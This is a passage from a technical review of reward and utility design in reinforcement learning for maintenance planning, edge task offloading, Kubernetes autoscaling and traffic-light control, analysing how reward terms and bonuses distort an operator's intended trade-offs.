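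A less obvious problem with the FMECA utility is that its logarithm makes each further percentage point of risk count for less, until the risk reaches 20%. At equal cost, a plan with an even chance of a 2% or a 16% risk has an average risk score of 3.8, which is better than the 4.4 for a plan with a certain 9% risk. The function therefore favours the kind of gamble that van Remmerden and colleagues wanted to avoid by using expected utility. Still, the scoring comes from the city's asset managers, who can recognise and debate it more easily than a weight that an engineer picked.

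Even a well-chosen utility function depends on the risk estimates that go into it. For a group of three poles with one failed, the estimated annual collapse risk was 12% in the 2023 version of the study and 1% in the 2024 version.

In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object to the usual practice of adjusting a reward until the behaviour looks acceptable. The engineer has to guess how each change will affect the policy, and ends up making choices that a government or an owner should make. They would rather compute a set of policies with different trade-offs and let the responsible people choose. They cite one study of a clutch controller that used a single hand-made reward and got acceptable results, and a second that tried several utility functions and found better policies.

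Presenting a set of trade-offs leaves the decision with people, but the set can be hard to use. With only cost and risk, the options form a curve that a city council could read. Hayes and colleagues mention an analysis of buying a single tank that involves seventeen objectives, and no simple chart can show the trade-offs among so many. Extra objectives are also a problem for MO-DCMAC, even though it learns only one policy for a given utility function. Its critic needs 121 grid points for two objectives, 1,331 for three and 14,641 for four, so van Remmerden and colleagues left out other objectives that matter to a city, such as keeping the quay open.

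## Edge computing tasks: how a bonus changes the weight of a missed deadline

An operator can know exactly how much a missed deadline in one class of task should count relative to another and still train an agent on a different ratio. Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru (2026), in *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum*, found that this happens when a reward adds a bonus for every task that finishes on time and subtracts a different penalty for each class of late task. They used simulated networks small enough to solve exactly, so they could measure how much of an agent's shortfall came from its reward and how much from learning.

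### Two nearby servers and a distant cloud

The networks process tasks from the Internet of Things (IoT), the sensors and machines in factories, buildings and hospitals that send their data elsewhere for computation. An edge node, a small server near the device, can return a result within tens of milliseconds but quickly reaches capacity. A cloud data centre has ample capacity but takes more than 100 milliseconds. Engineers call the choice between them task offloading.

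The smallest system, which Golla and colleagues call nominal, has two identical edge nodes and a cloud. One task arrives at each step, and it is equally likely to be a critical task with a deadline of 50 milliseconds or an analytics task with a deadline of 90. An edge node takes 30 milliseconds when its queue is empty and 15 more for each task already waiting. A critical task can therefore have at most one task ahead of it and still finish on time, and an analytics task can have at most four. In this system, any task sent to the cloud misses its deadline.

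Some tasks have to miss their deadlines. Each of the two nodes finishes a task with probability 0.6 per step, so together they can finish 1.2 tasks per step on average. Tasks also arrive at an average of 1.2 per step, including a background task from other devices that joins the shorter queue every fifth step. This leaves no spare capacity, so the queues grow unless the agent sends some tasks to the cloud. The agent observes both queue lengths, the class of the new task and the number of steps left in the 200-step run.

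The operator gives a missed critical task a weight of 10 and a missed analytics task a weight of 2. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two miss rates, the expected cost per task is

$$J = 0.5 \times 10\,v_1 + 0.5 \times 2\,v_2 = 5v_1 + v_2 .$$

Golla and colleagues call $J$ the SLA cost and judge every policy by it.

### What the bonus does to the penalties

The reward for a task of class $c$ is

$$R_t = \beta\,(1-m_t) - w_c\,m_t - \kappa\,\mathbb{1}[\text{cloud}] ,$$

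where $m_t$ is 1 if the task misses its limit and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\beta$ is 1, $w_c$ is the penalty for the class, and $\kappa = 0.1$ is a small charge for using the cloud. Collecting the terms in $m_t$ gives

$$R_t = \beta - (w_c+\beta)\,m_t - \kappa\,\mathbb{1}[\text{cloud}] .$$

A late task costs the agent the penalty and also the bonus it would have earned. Class $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the tasks on average, whatever the agent does, so the expected total over $T$ steps is

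$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\Big] = T\beta - T\sum_c p_c\,(w_c+\beta)\,v_c - \kappa\,n_{\text{cloud}} ,$$

where $n_{\text{cloud}}$ is the expected number of tasks sent to the cloud. The first term is the same for every policy. Apart from the small cloud charge, a perfect learner therefore minimises misses weighted by $w_c + \beta$, which is Proposition 1 of the paper. If the designer copies the operator's weights of 10 and 2 into the reward, they act as 11 and 3. The ratio is 3.7, where the operator wanted 5.

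The bonus would only rescale the reward if there were a single class of task, but with two classes it adds the same amount to both penalties, which raises the smaller one by a larger proportion. A bonus of 10 would turn penalties of 10 and 2 into 20 and 12, reducing their ratio from 5 to about 1.7. Such a bonus also isn't a difference of potentials, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues on safe additions to a reward doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

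The proof requires that the agent's actions don't affect which tasks arrive. If devices resent late tasks, for example, a miss would change later arrivals and the formula would no longer hold exactly.

To restore the operator's ratio, Golla and colleagues choose penalties that become proportional to the operator's weights $e_c$ once the bonus is added:

$$w_c + \beta = \alpha\,e_c .$$

The factor $\alpha$ is chosen to keep the average penalty at 6, so that the rewards being compared are of similar size. The operator's weights, 10 and 2, also average 6, so $\alpha = (6+1)/6 = 7/6$. Scaling the weights by $\alpha$ and subtracting the bonus of 1 gives penalties of 10.67 and 1.33. A missed deadline also loses the bonus, so these penalties act as 11.67 and 2.33, which have the same ratio of 5 as the operator's weights. A simpler solution is to drop the bonus and use 10 and 2 as the penalties.

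The formula can produce a negative penalty when the weights are far apart. At a ratio of 50 to 1 and the same average, the analytics penalty is −0.73, so the agent receives a reward of 0.73 for a missed analytics task. Finishing the task on time still gives a higher reward, by 0.27, because the agent then receives 1.

Published rewards combine bonuses and penalties in this way. Golla and colleagues point to a scheduler for Gold, Silver and Bronze customers that Yamsani and Chenna Reddy described in February 2026. Its reward adds a success term to a penalty. The formula varies only the penalty by tier, although the text also mentions larger bonuses for Gold. In *An Agentic AI Framework with Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a scheduler for drone deliveries gains a fixed amount for each completed task and loses a fixed amount for each missed deadline. These amounts are the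 same for all tasks, so there is no ratio between classes to distort. If a designer later raised the deadline penalty for urgent deliveries only, and late deliveries also forfeited the completion bonus, the ratio between the weights of urgent and ordinary missed deadlines would be smaller than intended.

### Solving each reward exactly

The nominal system has 32,400 states (81 combinations of queue lengths × 2 classes × 200 steps), few enough for dynamic programming to solve the problem exactly. Because a run has a fixed length, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards, choosing in each state the action with the lowest expected cost from there to the end.

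Golla and colleagues run this calculation with two costs. The first, the operator's weight times the chance of a miss, gives the true optimum. The second, the negative of the reward, gives the policy that is optimal for that reward. They then score the second policy by the operator's cost. Any gap between its score and the optimum's comes from the reward alone, because the calculation involves no learning.

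They also record a trained network's preferred action in every state and compute the exact score of the resulting policy. Any gap beyond the one caused by the reward itself comes from learning. The bearing and sewer studies published no such calculation, so readers have to work out from their figures what a perfect learner would have done.

Three larger systems make the problem more realistic. Their edge nodes differ in speed, background tasks arrive at random, and the cloud sometimes meets the longer time limits. Two of the systems have three classes of task, with weights of 10, 4 and 1. The table shows how far each policy's SLA cost is above the optimum. In each cell, the first figure is for the policy that is optimal under the reward, and the second is the mean for ten agents trained with PPO.

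| System | One penalty for all classes | Operator's weights, uncorrected | Corrected penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nodes, 2 classes | 95% / 117% | 1.0% / 11% | 0.0% / 9% |
| 3 nodes, 2 classes | 65% / 137% | 1.1% / 45% | 0.1% / 41% |
| 3 nodes, 3 classes | 116% / 243% | 10.4% / 68% | 0.0% / 55% |
| 4 nodes, 3 classes | 118% / 286% | 4.9% / 76% | 0.1% / 68% |

With a perfect learner, a single penalty for all classes leaves the cost 65% to 118% above the optimum. The uncorrected weights leave it up to 10.4% above the optimum, and the corrected weights at most 0.13%. The cloud charge accounts for the gap that remains with the corrected weights.

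The bonus does more harm with three classes because the intended ratios are wider. Weights of 10, 4 and 1 act as 11, 5 and 2, so the most important class counts 5.5 times as much as the least important one instead of 10 times. When Golla and colleagues varied the ratio in the nominal system, the uncorrected reward stayed within 1.5% of the optimum up to a ratio of 10 but was 27% above it at 50, where the bonus reduces the effective ratio to about 10. The single penalty's gap from the optimum grew from 17% at a ratio of 2 to 589% at 50.

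The proposition applies to rewards without discounting, but training used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, which leaves a reward at the end of the run with 13% of its weight. In the largest system, discounting moves the optimal policy for the corrected reward to 4.1% above the optimum, and the optimal policy for the single penalty to 174% above it.

### A better average with more critical misses

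In *Deep Reinforcement Learning techniques for dynamic task offloading*, Nieto, de la Iglesia and colleagues (2024) give every failed task the same penalty of 0.1, although their tasks fall into three classes with different time limits. They reason that a late result is useless but not catastrophic. A single penalty is sound if a late smart-sensor reading matters no more than a late batch of meter data. They report battery levels, the agents' decisions and an average quality score, none of which would show that one class was missing its limits more often than another.

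Golla and colleagues adopted the single penalty from this design and set it at 6, the average of the operator's weights. The next table compares policies in the nominal system. The reservation rule sends an analytics task to an edge node only when one has an empty queue. The deadline rule picks the fastest edge node if the task will finish on time there, and the cloud otherwise.

| Policy | Critical misses | Analytics misses | All misses | SLA cost |
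|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 2.1% | 15.8% | 8.9% | 0.261 |
| Optimal policy, uncorrected weights | 2.4% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 0.264 |
| Optimal policy, single penalty | 10.2% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.510 |
| PPO, corrected penalties | 2.7% | 14.8% | 8.8% | 0.284 |
| PPO, uncorrected weights | 2.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% | 0.291 |
| PPO, single penalty | 11.3% | 0.2% | 5.8% | 0.566 |
| Reservation rule | 1.3% | 24.1% | 12.7% | 0.304 |
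| Deadline rule | 11.7% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 0.583 |

The agents with a single penalty have the lowest overall miss rates of the trained agents, 5.8% with PPO and 5.6% with DQN. Yet the PPO agents miss 11.3% of critical tasks, about four times as many as those with separate penalties. The single-penalty agents would meet a service-level agreement that required 94% of all tasks to finish on time, although the true optimum would violate it.

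To protect critical tasks, an agent has to keep the queues short by rejecting analytics tasks that an edge node could have finished on time. Each rejection is a certain miss now, but it makes later critical tasks more likely to succeed. When all misses carry the same penalty, this is rarely worthwhile, so the agent lets the queues grow and gives up on critical tasks that arrive when the queues are long.

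Golla and colleagues compute the trade-off by minimising $\mu v_1 + (1-\mu)v_2$ for 101 values of $\mu$ between 0 and 1. Each ratio of weights selects one point on the resulting curve, and no policy can achieve a pair of miss rates below the curve. Moving from a ratio of 1 to 3.7 cuts critical misses by 7.8 percentage points and adds 14.3 points of analytics misses, or fewer than two analytics misses for each critical one avoided. Moving from 3.7 to 5 cuts critical misses by another 0.3 points and adds 1.5 points of analytics misses. At the operator's ratio of 5, the benefit of this last step barely outweighs the added analytics misses, which explains why the bonus raises the cost by only 1% in this system.

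*Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) describes a similar choice in scheduling requests to language models. One method completed about 5.7 requests per second and another 3.9, but the slowest 5% of short requests took at least 415 milliseconds under the first method and at least 355 under the second. The paper presents these as two points on one trade-off, where the choice depends on the operator's priorities.

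The overall share of requests served on time can hide a neglected class in real services too. *Cascade* (2026), also about language models, reports that serving the shortest jobs first minimises the total number of missed targets but starves requests with long inputs. It measures the share on time separately for each range of input length. *Agar* (Deshpande, Yadwadkar and Arun, 2026), a tool for scaling web applications, likewise sets a separate response-time limit for each type of request. A single 95th percentile across all requests would be a weaker check. The slowest 5% of requests don't affect it, so a type that makes up less than 5% of the traffic could miss its limit every time while the overall figure still met its target.

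Pooled figures can also hide an improvement. When a scheduler speeds up important requests by delaying others, the pooled response time may stay the same or get slightly worse, according to *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026). An operator who watched only that number might switch off a scheduler that was working as intended.

### Where the trained agents fall short

In the nominal system, PPO with separate penalties is 11% above the optimum with the uncorrected weights and 9% above it with the corrected ones. The reward explains only one percentage point of the 11. With a single penalty, the reward explains 95 of the 117 percentage points above the optimum. The single-penalty agent therefore needs a different reward, while more training or a better algorithm could help the agent with separate penalties.

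The choice of algorithm also matters. DQN with the uncorrected weights ended 26% above the optimum. A third algorithm, A2C, adjusts its policy directly, as PPO does, but doesn't limit the size of each change. It ended 262% above the optimum with separate penalties and 160% above with a single one, so someone who had tried only A2C might have concluded that a single penalty is better.

Correcting for the bonus made no statistically significant difference to PPO in any of the four systems. PPO's mean cost was lower with the correction in all four, but the reduction was small compared with the variation between training runs. An operator using a similar learner gains far more from giving each class its own penalty than from correcting those penalties, although the correction adds no overhead.

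In the larger systems, the agents with separate penalties have costs 41% to 76% above the optimum, and nearly all of that gap comes from learning. They rank the classes correctly but protect the most important class, critical tasks, too little. With four nodes, they miss the deadline on 2.6% of critical tasks, compared with 1.0% under the optimum, and this class accounts for more than 80% of the excess cost.

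A simple rule does better there. It gives each class a latency threshold and a permitted set of edge nodes, such as only the slow ones for analytics. After tuning, it is 21% to 31% above the optimum, and no trained agent beats it in either three-class system. The comparison favours the rule somewhat, because Golla and colleagues tuned it on the exact model, while the agents learned only from rewards. But an operator who knows the network well enough to simulate it could also tune such a rule.

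Longer training didn't help. Golla and colleagues trained agents in the largest system for two million steps instead of 200,000. The mean gap was then 102% with the uncorrected weights and 75% with the corrected ones, and it had fluctuated for most of the run without a downward trend. They conclude that the gap isn't due to too little training. The longer run kept the same settings, including a fairly high learning rate of 0.001, so smaller updates might still have narrowed the gap.

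### Targets that no policy can meet

A designer can let the penalties adapt instead of fixing them. In Yamsani and Chenna Reddy's design, the penalty for a tier rises while its miss rate is above target, much like the Lagrange multipliers in the Virginia road study. Golla and colleagues rebuilt the design for the nominal system with a target of 5% for each class, based on the original's overall goal of 95% compliance. The penalties started at 10 and 2 and changed after every task in proportion to the gap between the recent miss rate and 5%.

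No policy can meet both targets. At $\mu = 0.62$, the exact solution shows that every policy satisfies

$$0.62\,v_1 + 0.38\,v_2 \ge 0.059 .$$

If both miss rates were 5% or less, the left side would be at most 0.05. The same inequality shows that no common target below 5.9% can be met.

As a result, both penalties ended training above their starting values.

| Version | Final penalties | Effective ratio with the bonus | Critical misses | SLA cost above optimum |
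|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design, small steps | 11.0 and 4.9 | 2.0 | 5.6% | 38% |
| Full design, large steps | 28.8 and 15.8 | 1.8 | 6.3% | 47% |
| Adaptive penalties only | 37.8 and 24.1 | 1.5 | 7.1% | 58% |

The full design also gives the agent estimates of the risk of missing a deadline and prevents it from choosing edge nodes that would finish too late. All three versions have a lower cost than the single penalty but a higher cost than the operator's fixed weights. The version with small steps probably did best because its penalties had changed least by the end of training.

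The ratio shrinks because the common target conflicts with the operator's weights. Under the optimal policy, critical tasks miss 2.1% of the time and analytics tasks 15.8%. Starting from that policy, the update would lower the critical penalty and raise the analytics one, and the agent would accept more analytics tasks until critical misses also passed 5%. Both penalties would then rise. Because each rises in proportion to how far its miss rate exceeds the target, the process pushes the two miss rates towards each other, while the operator wanted them far apart. The weighting in the inequality corresponds to a ratio of 1.6, which is close to the final ratio of the penalties, probably not by coincidence.

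Theory gives no reason to expect such penalties to settle. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) notes that the multiplier becomes infinite when no policy can satisfy the constraints. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) prove that rising penalties lead to a policy within the limit, but they assume that any policy whose violation can't be reduced by small changes already meets the limit. That assumption fails if no policy can meet the limit. Their algorithm also allows a cap on the multiplier, but a cap wouldn't fix this design, because if both penalties rose to the same cap, the agent would have a single penalty for all classes.

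To test adaptive penalties under fairer conditions, Golla and colleagues trained another agent with a reachable target. They held the analytics penalty at 2 and let the critical penalty adapt until critical misses fell to 2.1%, the rate under the true optimum. This agent's cost was 10% above the optimum, and it beat the reservation rule in all ten training runs. Its critical penalty rose from 10 to 13.7. Adding the bonus of 1 to each penalty gives a ratio of 14.7 to 3, or 4.9 to 1, so the adjustment almost cancelled the bonus's effect without anyone having to know about it.

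Even so, only one run in ten met the target, and the average critical miss rate was 2.6%. The penalty rises in proportion to the excess, so it changes slowly when the excess is only half a percentage point. In the four-node system, this agent was 68% above the optimum and no run met both targets. It didn't differ significantly from PPO with fixed weights in either system. The target also came from the exact solution, which an operator of a larger network wouldn't have.

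The evidence against the adaptive design comes from a reconstruction of it. Yamsani and Chenna Reddy don't state the starting penalties, the step size or the number of recent tasks used to measure the miss rate, so Golla and colleagues had to choose them. They also left out the original's network and resource pool, and set every system to full load. A network with spare capacity might meet both 5% targets and allow the penalties to settle.

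### When the network changes

Golla and colleagues tested how well the exact optimal policy performs when the system differs from the model used to compute it. They changed the nominal system in five ways, such as slowing service or adding background traffic, and reused the old policy each time. It stayed within 3.4% of the new optimum when tasks or service slowed down. But when background traffic rose from 0.2 to 0.3 tasks per step, it was 23% above the new optimum, while the simple reservation rule was only 6% above without retuning. PPO with the uncorrected weights was 6% to 27% above the new optimum across the five changes, and further training in the changed system improved its mean by at most seven percentage points.

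All four systems are synthetic. Waiting times grow linearly with the queue, the model leaves out energy use and transmission, and the agents observe the exact length of every queue. The percentages don't predict what a real operator would lose, but the bonus effect doesn't depend on these simplifications.

The main obstacle to using the exact test elsewhere is size. Each additional edge node multiplies the number of queue states by nine, and Golla and colleagues put the practical limit at four or five nodes. Solving the four-node system takes only about 0.3 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 73 seconds to train one agent. They suggest that designers of larger networks first check a reward on a version with fewer nodes.

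## Cloud scaling: weighing response time against resource use

Golla and colleagues fixed the number of servers and let the agent choose where each task ran. An autoscaler decides how much capacity to run. It adds copies of a program, called replicas, when demand rises and removes them when it falls. The service misses its response-time target if there are too few replicas, and the operator pays for idle machines if there are too many.

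Kubernetes, a widely used system for running replicas, has a built-in scaling rule. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes it as automatically matching capacity to demand. The rule typically checks processor use every 15 seconds and changes the number of replicas in proportion. If three replicas run at 90% and the target is 70%, the rule calculates $3 \times 90/70 \approx 3.9$ and rounds up to four.

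In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a learned autoscaler a very simple reward, which subtracts 0.01 per replica per step and 1 for each step that misses the target. Running ten replicas, the maximum, instead of one adds only 0.09 to the penalty per step, so it increases the expected reward if it lowers the chance of a miss by more than nine percentage points.

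Yet one of their six algorithms, DDPG, settled on a single replica in all five training runs. It averaged between 125 and 989 misses on the five workloads with changing demand, while PPO, trained on the same reward, averaged 19 or fewer. These figures can't be counts of steps, since a test has only 240, but the gap is too wide for this to matter. The algorithm is therefore at fault, not the reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that DDPG produces continuous numbers, which the simulation must convert to whole replicas, and that training was short. The built-in rule, with its usual 70% target, was cheaper than PPO on every workload. On bursty traffic, PPO cost 24% more than the rule but had 14 misses to the rule's 30.

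### Four terms and a forecast

Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026), in *Mitigating Temporal Blindness in Kubernetes Autoscaling*, designed a more detailed reward for a serverless function, a small program that a platform runs on request. On a test cluster, they replayed request rates recorded in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Once a minute, a PPO agent sets the processor target of the Kubernetes rule to 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, along with some other controls. The rule then changes the number of replicas. The agent's network has two layers of memory for recent measurements. The table gives the weights from the revised version of the study and the formulas from the first.

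| Term | Weight | Value before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.55 | 1 up to 20 ms, falling to 0.5 at 50 ms, negative beyond that |
| Processor use | 0.25 | 1 within 10 points of the agent's chosen target, less further away |
| Successful requests | 0.12 | 1 if at least 99% succeed, otherwise the logarithm of the share |
| Stability | 0.08 | −0.1 per replica added or removed, or −0.5 per replica if the change exceeds two |

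Beyond 50 ms, the response-time term is $-0.5\,(l-50)/0.1$, with a minimum of −1. If the response time $l$ is in milliseconds, as the limits in the paper are, the term reaches −1 at 50.2 ms, so slightly missing the limit is penalized as heavily as a collapse of the service. If the code uses seconds, the 0.1 is 100 ms and the term reaches −1 only at 250 ms, so a slight miss has almost no penalty.

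The processor term has a different weakness, which is that it compares actual use with a target the agent itself chose. An agent that picks 30% and achieves it gets the same reward as one that picks and achieves 90%, while running about three times as many replicas. The reward includes no direct penalty for the number of replicas. However, the published results don't show an agent running excess replicas. In the first version, the two-layer agent averaged 2.8 replicas, slightly fewer than a single-layer agent's 3.2.

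The first version also had a forecast term with a weight of 0.05, which the revision drops, while the response-time weight rises from 0.50 to 0.55. With $\rho$ replicas, a capacity of $C$ requests each and forecast demand $\hat N$, the term was

$$R_{\text{forecast}} = -\left(\frac{\rho\,C-\hat N}{\hat N}\right)^2 .$$

A good reason to leave the term out is that its penalty for too much capacity has no limit, while its penalty for too little never exceeds 1 before weighting. Capacity at six times the forecast incurs a penalty of 25, or 1.25 after weighting, which is more than the maximum total of the positive terms (0.87). In a quiet minute, a single replica might already have that much capacity. The term also rewards the agent for following a forecast even when the forecast is wrong.

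According to the first version, the agent scaled up slightly before demand rose. According to the revision, it followed demand and succeeded because it sized each response well and kept the capacity until a burst ended.

### Results

Shaikh and colleagues ran the revised experiments on two clusters, with several training runs on each. The average response time stayed within 50 ms for 98.8% of the test with the two-layer agent, compared with 49.6% for the single-layer agent and 43.5% for the Kubernetes rule with a 50% processor target. KEDA, a scaler that reacts to current load, had almost the same average response time as the two-layer agent but used four times as much replica time.

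The published figures suggest that the single-layer agent ran two replicas or fewer for 95.9% of the test because it failed to learn a better policy, not because the reward overvalued saving resources. Assuming the response-time formula is unchanged, the response-time term is never positive above 50 ms, so it could earn this agent at most $0.496 \times 0.55 = 0.27$ per step. Even with the maximum score on every other term, its total would be 0.64, while the two-layer agent earned about 0.74 and provided better service.

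### Changing the weights on old runs

To see how much the weights matter, Shaikh and colleagues raised and lowered each one by 50% and recomputed the reward on existing runs. The agent's behaviour stays the same, so the effect on the reward is simple arithmetic. If $\bar R_i$ is the average of term $i$ over a run, the mean reward is $\sum_i w_i \bar R_i$, and changing $w_i$ by 50% changes the mean reward by half of $w_i \bar R_i$.

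| Term | Contribution to mean reward | Effect of raising the weight by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.449 | +0.225 |
| Processor use | 0.230 | +0.115 |
| Successful requests | 0.120 | +0.060 |
| Stability | −0.055 | −0.028 |

The response-time weight affects the score most, largely because it is the biggest weight, but this doesn't show how an agent trained with a different weight would behave. A penalty can also contribute little to the score because it prevents the outcome it penalizes. The planner in the bearing study never let a bearing fail, so recomputing its cost with a different failure penalty would suggest that the penalty is irrelevant, even though it determines whether repairs are worthwhile.

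Rescoring old runs is more useful for checking whether a ranking of finished policies depends on the weights. Halving the response-time weight lowers the two-layer agent's reward to 0.52, while the single-layer agent could earn at most 0.51. The two-layer agent still ranks higher, though possibly by only 0.01.

To learn how the weights affect behaviour, one would have to train new agents several times at each setting and compare the share of late intervals, the replica time and the number of scaling changes. The agents' rewards can't be meaningfully compared because each setting defines the reward differently. On a real cluster, at one decision a minute, a single pass through the first version's 2,500 training steps takes about 42 hours, so nine settings with five runs each would take 78 days.

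Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIR*, could run a test of this kind more easily because their autoscaler needs no training. It is a language model that reads examples of earlier decisions with their rewards and proposes the next change. Its standard weights are 0.7 for improvements in response time and 0.3 for cost. On a text-generation service, the 99th percentile of response time was 902 ms with these weights, 936 ms with equal weights and 1,149 ms with weights that favoured cost. Results on this service varied by up to 8% between runs, so only the slowdown with the cost-focused weights is clear. Su and colleagues don't report how much money those weights saved, which an operator would need to know to choose between the settings.

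### Flapping and the price of preventing it

Flapping is repeated scaling up and down in response to brief changes in demand. It wastes work, and users wait while new replicas start. Kubernetes reduces flapping with a stabilisation window, which is five minutes by default. It removes replicas only down to the highest number the scaling rule recommended during that window. Huawei Cloud's *HPA Scale-in Stabilization Window* warns that too short a window leads to repeated creation and deletion of replicas, while too long a window keeps unneeded ones running.

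Limits on scaling up put both users and money at risk. In one example from *KEP-853*, a Kubernetes design proposal for such limits, the autoscaler adds at most one replica every five minutes, so a service that suddenly needs four replicas instead of one would wait about 15 minutes to have all four.

The stability term in Shaikh and colleagues' reward penalises adding and removing replicas equally. Suppose a burst requires 30 more replicas. Adding them at once incurs a penalty of $0.08 \times 0.5 \times 30 = 1.2$. Adding two a minute reduces the penalty to 0.24 but takes 15 minutes. Each minute at the worst response-time score instead of the best lowers the reward by 1.1, so the 0.96 reduction in the penalty doesn't make up for even one such minute. If the stability weight were ten times as large, the reduction would be 9.6, enough to outweigh almost nine minutes of the worst response times.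 A designer who wants to prevent flapping without delaying the addition of replicas could penalise only removals, as the stabilisation window in effect does.

With the weight actually used, the agent still made large jumps. In the revision, it added or removed about 1,400 replicas in total over a test. If the stability formula is unchanged, the stability term's contribution of −0.055 implies that more than nine-tenths of these changes came in jumps of more than two replicas.

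A low number of changes is also an unreliable sign of good control. In the first version, an agent trained with a variant of DQN made no changes, keeping one replica throughout, and its response time exceeded 50 ms in 75% of intervals. The two-layer agent made 432 changes and exceeded the limit in 3% of intervals.

### Near misses and bad misses

Rewards that penalise a missed target can treat the size of the miss very differently. The next table applies several reward formulas to a service with a 50 ms limit that has spare capacity at 25 ms, just misses at 55 ms and badly misses at 100 ms. *MSARS* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) divides a response-time score by a measure of poor resource use. *SLA-MORL* (Mostafa, Mohan and Wang, 2025) assigns processors to machine-learning training jobs, so its columns show a job that meets its deadline, exceeds it by 10% or exceeds it by 100%, with assumed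 severities of 0, 0.1 and 1.

| Quantity | 25 ms | 55 ms | 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues: weighted response-time term, in milliseconds | 0.50 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| The same term, in seconds | 0.50 | −0.01 | −0.14 |
| Hu and colleagues: response-time score | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Su and colleagues: penalty for a missed target | 0 | −0.21 | −3.00 |
| Su and colleagues: bonus for changing one replica | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
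| Mostafa and colleagues: weight on time, balanced setting | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

Under Hu and colleagues' formula, a 10% miss lowers the score by only 1%, so even a small improvement in resource use can justify the miss. SAIR's penalty, $1-(L/T)^2$ for response time $L$ and limit $T$, is also small for slight misses but grows quickly.

SAIR's bonus is meant to encourage decisive action while the target is missed. It equals

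$$0.3\left(\frac{L}{T}-1\right)\mu ,$$

where $\mu$ measures the size of the change. Since $\mu$ adds up absolute values, removing a replica earns the same bonus as adding one. At 100 ms, removing one replica earns 0.45 compared with doing nothing, plus a little for the lower cost. If the removal slows the service, the penalty and the response-time term cancel the bonus once response time passes about 105 ms (taking 50 ms as the baseline for that term). But removing a replica from a stage that isn't holding up the others might not slow it at all.

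Another term in the reward could favour resource cuts more strongly. SAIR gives a configuration at least 1 if no earlier one was both faster and cheaper, and less than 0.8 otherwise. The cheapest configuration so far therefore always gets at least 1, however slow it is. If we ignore the smaller terms, its total reward stays positive until response time reaches $\sqrt2$ times the limit, or 71 ms here. SAIR stores decisions with positive rewards as good examples, so it could store the decision to use this configuration even when it exceeds the limit.

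Several safeguards work against this. Removing one replica when response time is twice the limit can't earn a positive total reward, so it never becomes an example. The controller can remove only one replica per stage at a time and must wait two minutes between removals. The language model's instructions also describe a missed limit as a system failure. In the tests, SAIR had the lowest or joint-lowest 99th-percentile response time on every service and workload, and removing the bonus made SAIR 11% slower on text generation. The weakness is therefore only in the formula, and counting only added capacity in $\mu$ would remove it from the bonus.

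SLA-MORL changes the weights instead. For each objective with a violation of severity $v_i$ between 0 and 1, it adds $0.5\,v_i$ to the weight, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. This weakens a user's preference for speed when time and cost limits are both badly missed. For example, weights of 0.6 for time and 0.1 for cost become 0.55 and 0.30, so their ratio falls from 6 to 1.8. The adaptive penalties that Golla and colleagues rebuilt similarly narrowed the gap between two classes of task.

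Weights that change during training can also reward an agent for slowing down and then speeding up again. The time term rewards improvements in training speed. If it penalizes slowdowns at the same rate, an agent could lose speed while the deadline is safe, when the term's weight is 0.30, and regain it after a violation, when the weight is 0.53. Like the bicycle agent riding in circles, it would gain reward from each round unless the separate penalty for violations were large enough. Mostafa and colleagues don't give the size of that penalty, and nothing in their results suggests that their agent did this.

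In tests on 13 training jobs, the method met the user's limits in 61.8% of cases when time had priority, 77.1% when cost had priority and 82.1% in the balanced setting. A fixed allocation met them in 17.4%, 33.8% and 39.2% of cases, respectively. Fixing the weights reduced compliance by 31% on average, which supports adapting them.

The size of the advantage is uncertain, however. A second table in the paper gives the fixed allocation an overall score of 59.1%, although the three figures above average 30.1%. The claimed "73.4% improvement" in compliance also appears to be the compliance rate itself, since the method's three rates average 73.7%. Some of the gain in speed may come from using more hardware. When time was the priority, the agent used up to four graphics processors and cut training time by 63.7% compared with using one. By the paper's scaling formula, using four throughout would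 cut it by 71%.

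## Traffic control: speed and queue measures in place of travel time

An autoscaler can measure response times every minute, but a traffic controller can measure a vehicle's travel time only when the journey ends. By then the signals have changed many times, and no single change clearly explains how long the journey took. Designers therefore usually reward queue lengths, waiting times or speeds, which a simulator can report after every decision. Some of these quantities add up to travel time, while others stop tracking it once an agent optimises them.

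### Six terms for one traffic light

*IntelliLight* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) trained a DQN agent to control the lights at one intersection. Every five seconds, the agent either keeps the current green light or gives green to the other road. Its reward is a weighted sum of six terms.

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Queue length (vehicles slower than 0.1 metres per second) | −0.25 |
| Delay (1 minus average speed divided by the speed limit, summed over lanes) | −0.25 |
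| Time that vehicles have waited since they last moved | −0.25 |
| Signal change (1 or 0) | −5 |
| Vehicles that passed since the last decision | +1 |
| Minutes those vehicles had spent on the approach | +1 |

A signal change lowers the reward as much as 20 queuing vehicles do over one decision. To show why changes matter, Wei and colleagues describe a road where traffic comes only in the first 80 seconds of every two minutes. In the empty 40 seconds, a reward that counts only waiting and passing vehicles would be the same whether the light stayed red or changed every ten seconds.

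The last weight has the wrong sign for an operator who wants short journeys, since it gives the agent more reward the longer a vehicle took to get through. This probably does little harm, because holding a vehicle for another minute adds 1 to the reward through this term but subtracts 3 through the queue term alone. The discount factor of 0.8 per decision also shrinks any reward a minute away to 7% of its value.

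The whole sum tracks travel time poorly. The next table shows average results at 24 intersections in Jinan, China, using recorded traffic. The threshold rule changes the light when enough cars are waiting.

| Controller | Reward | Travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| IntelliLight | −3.9 | 50 |
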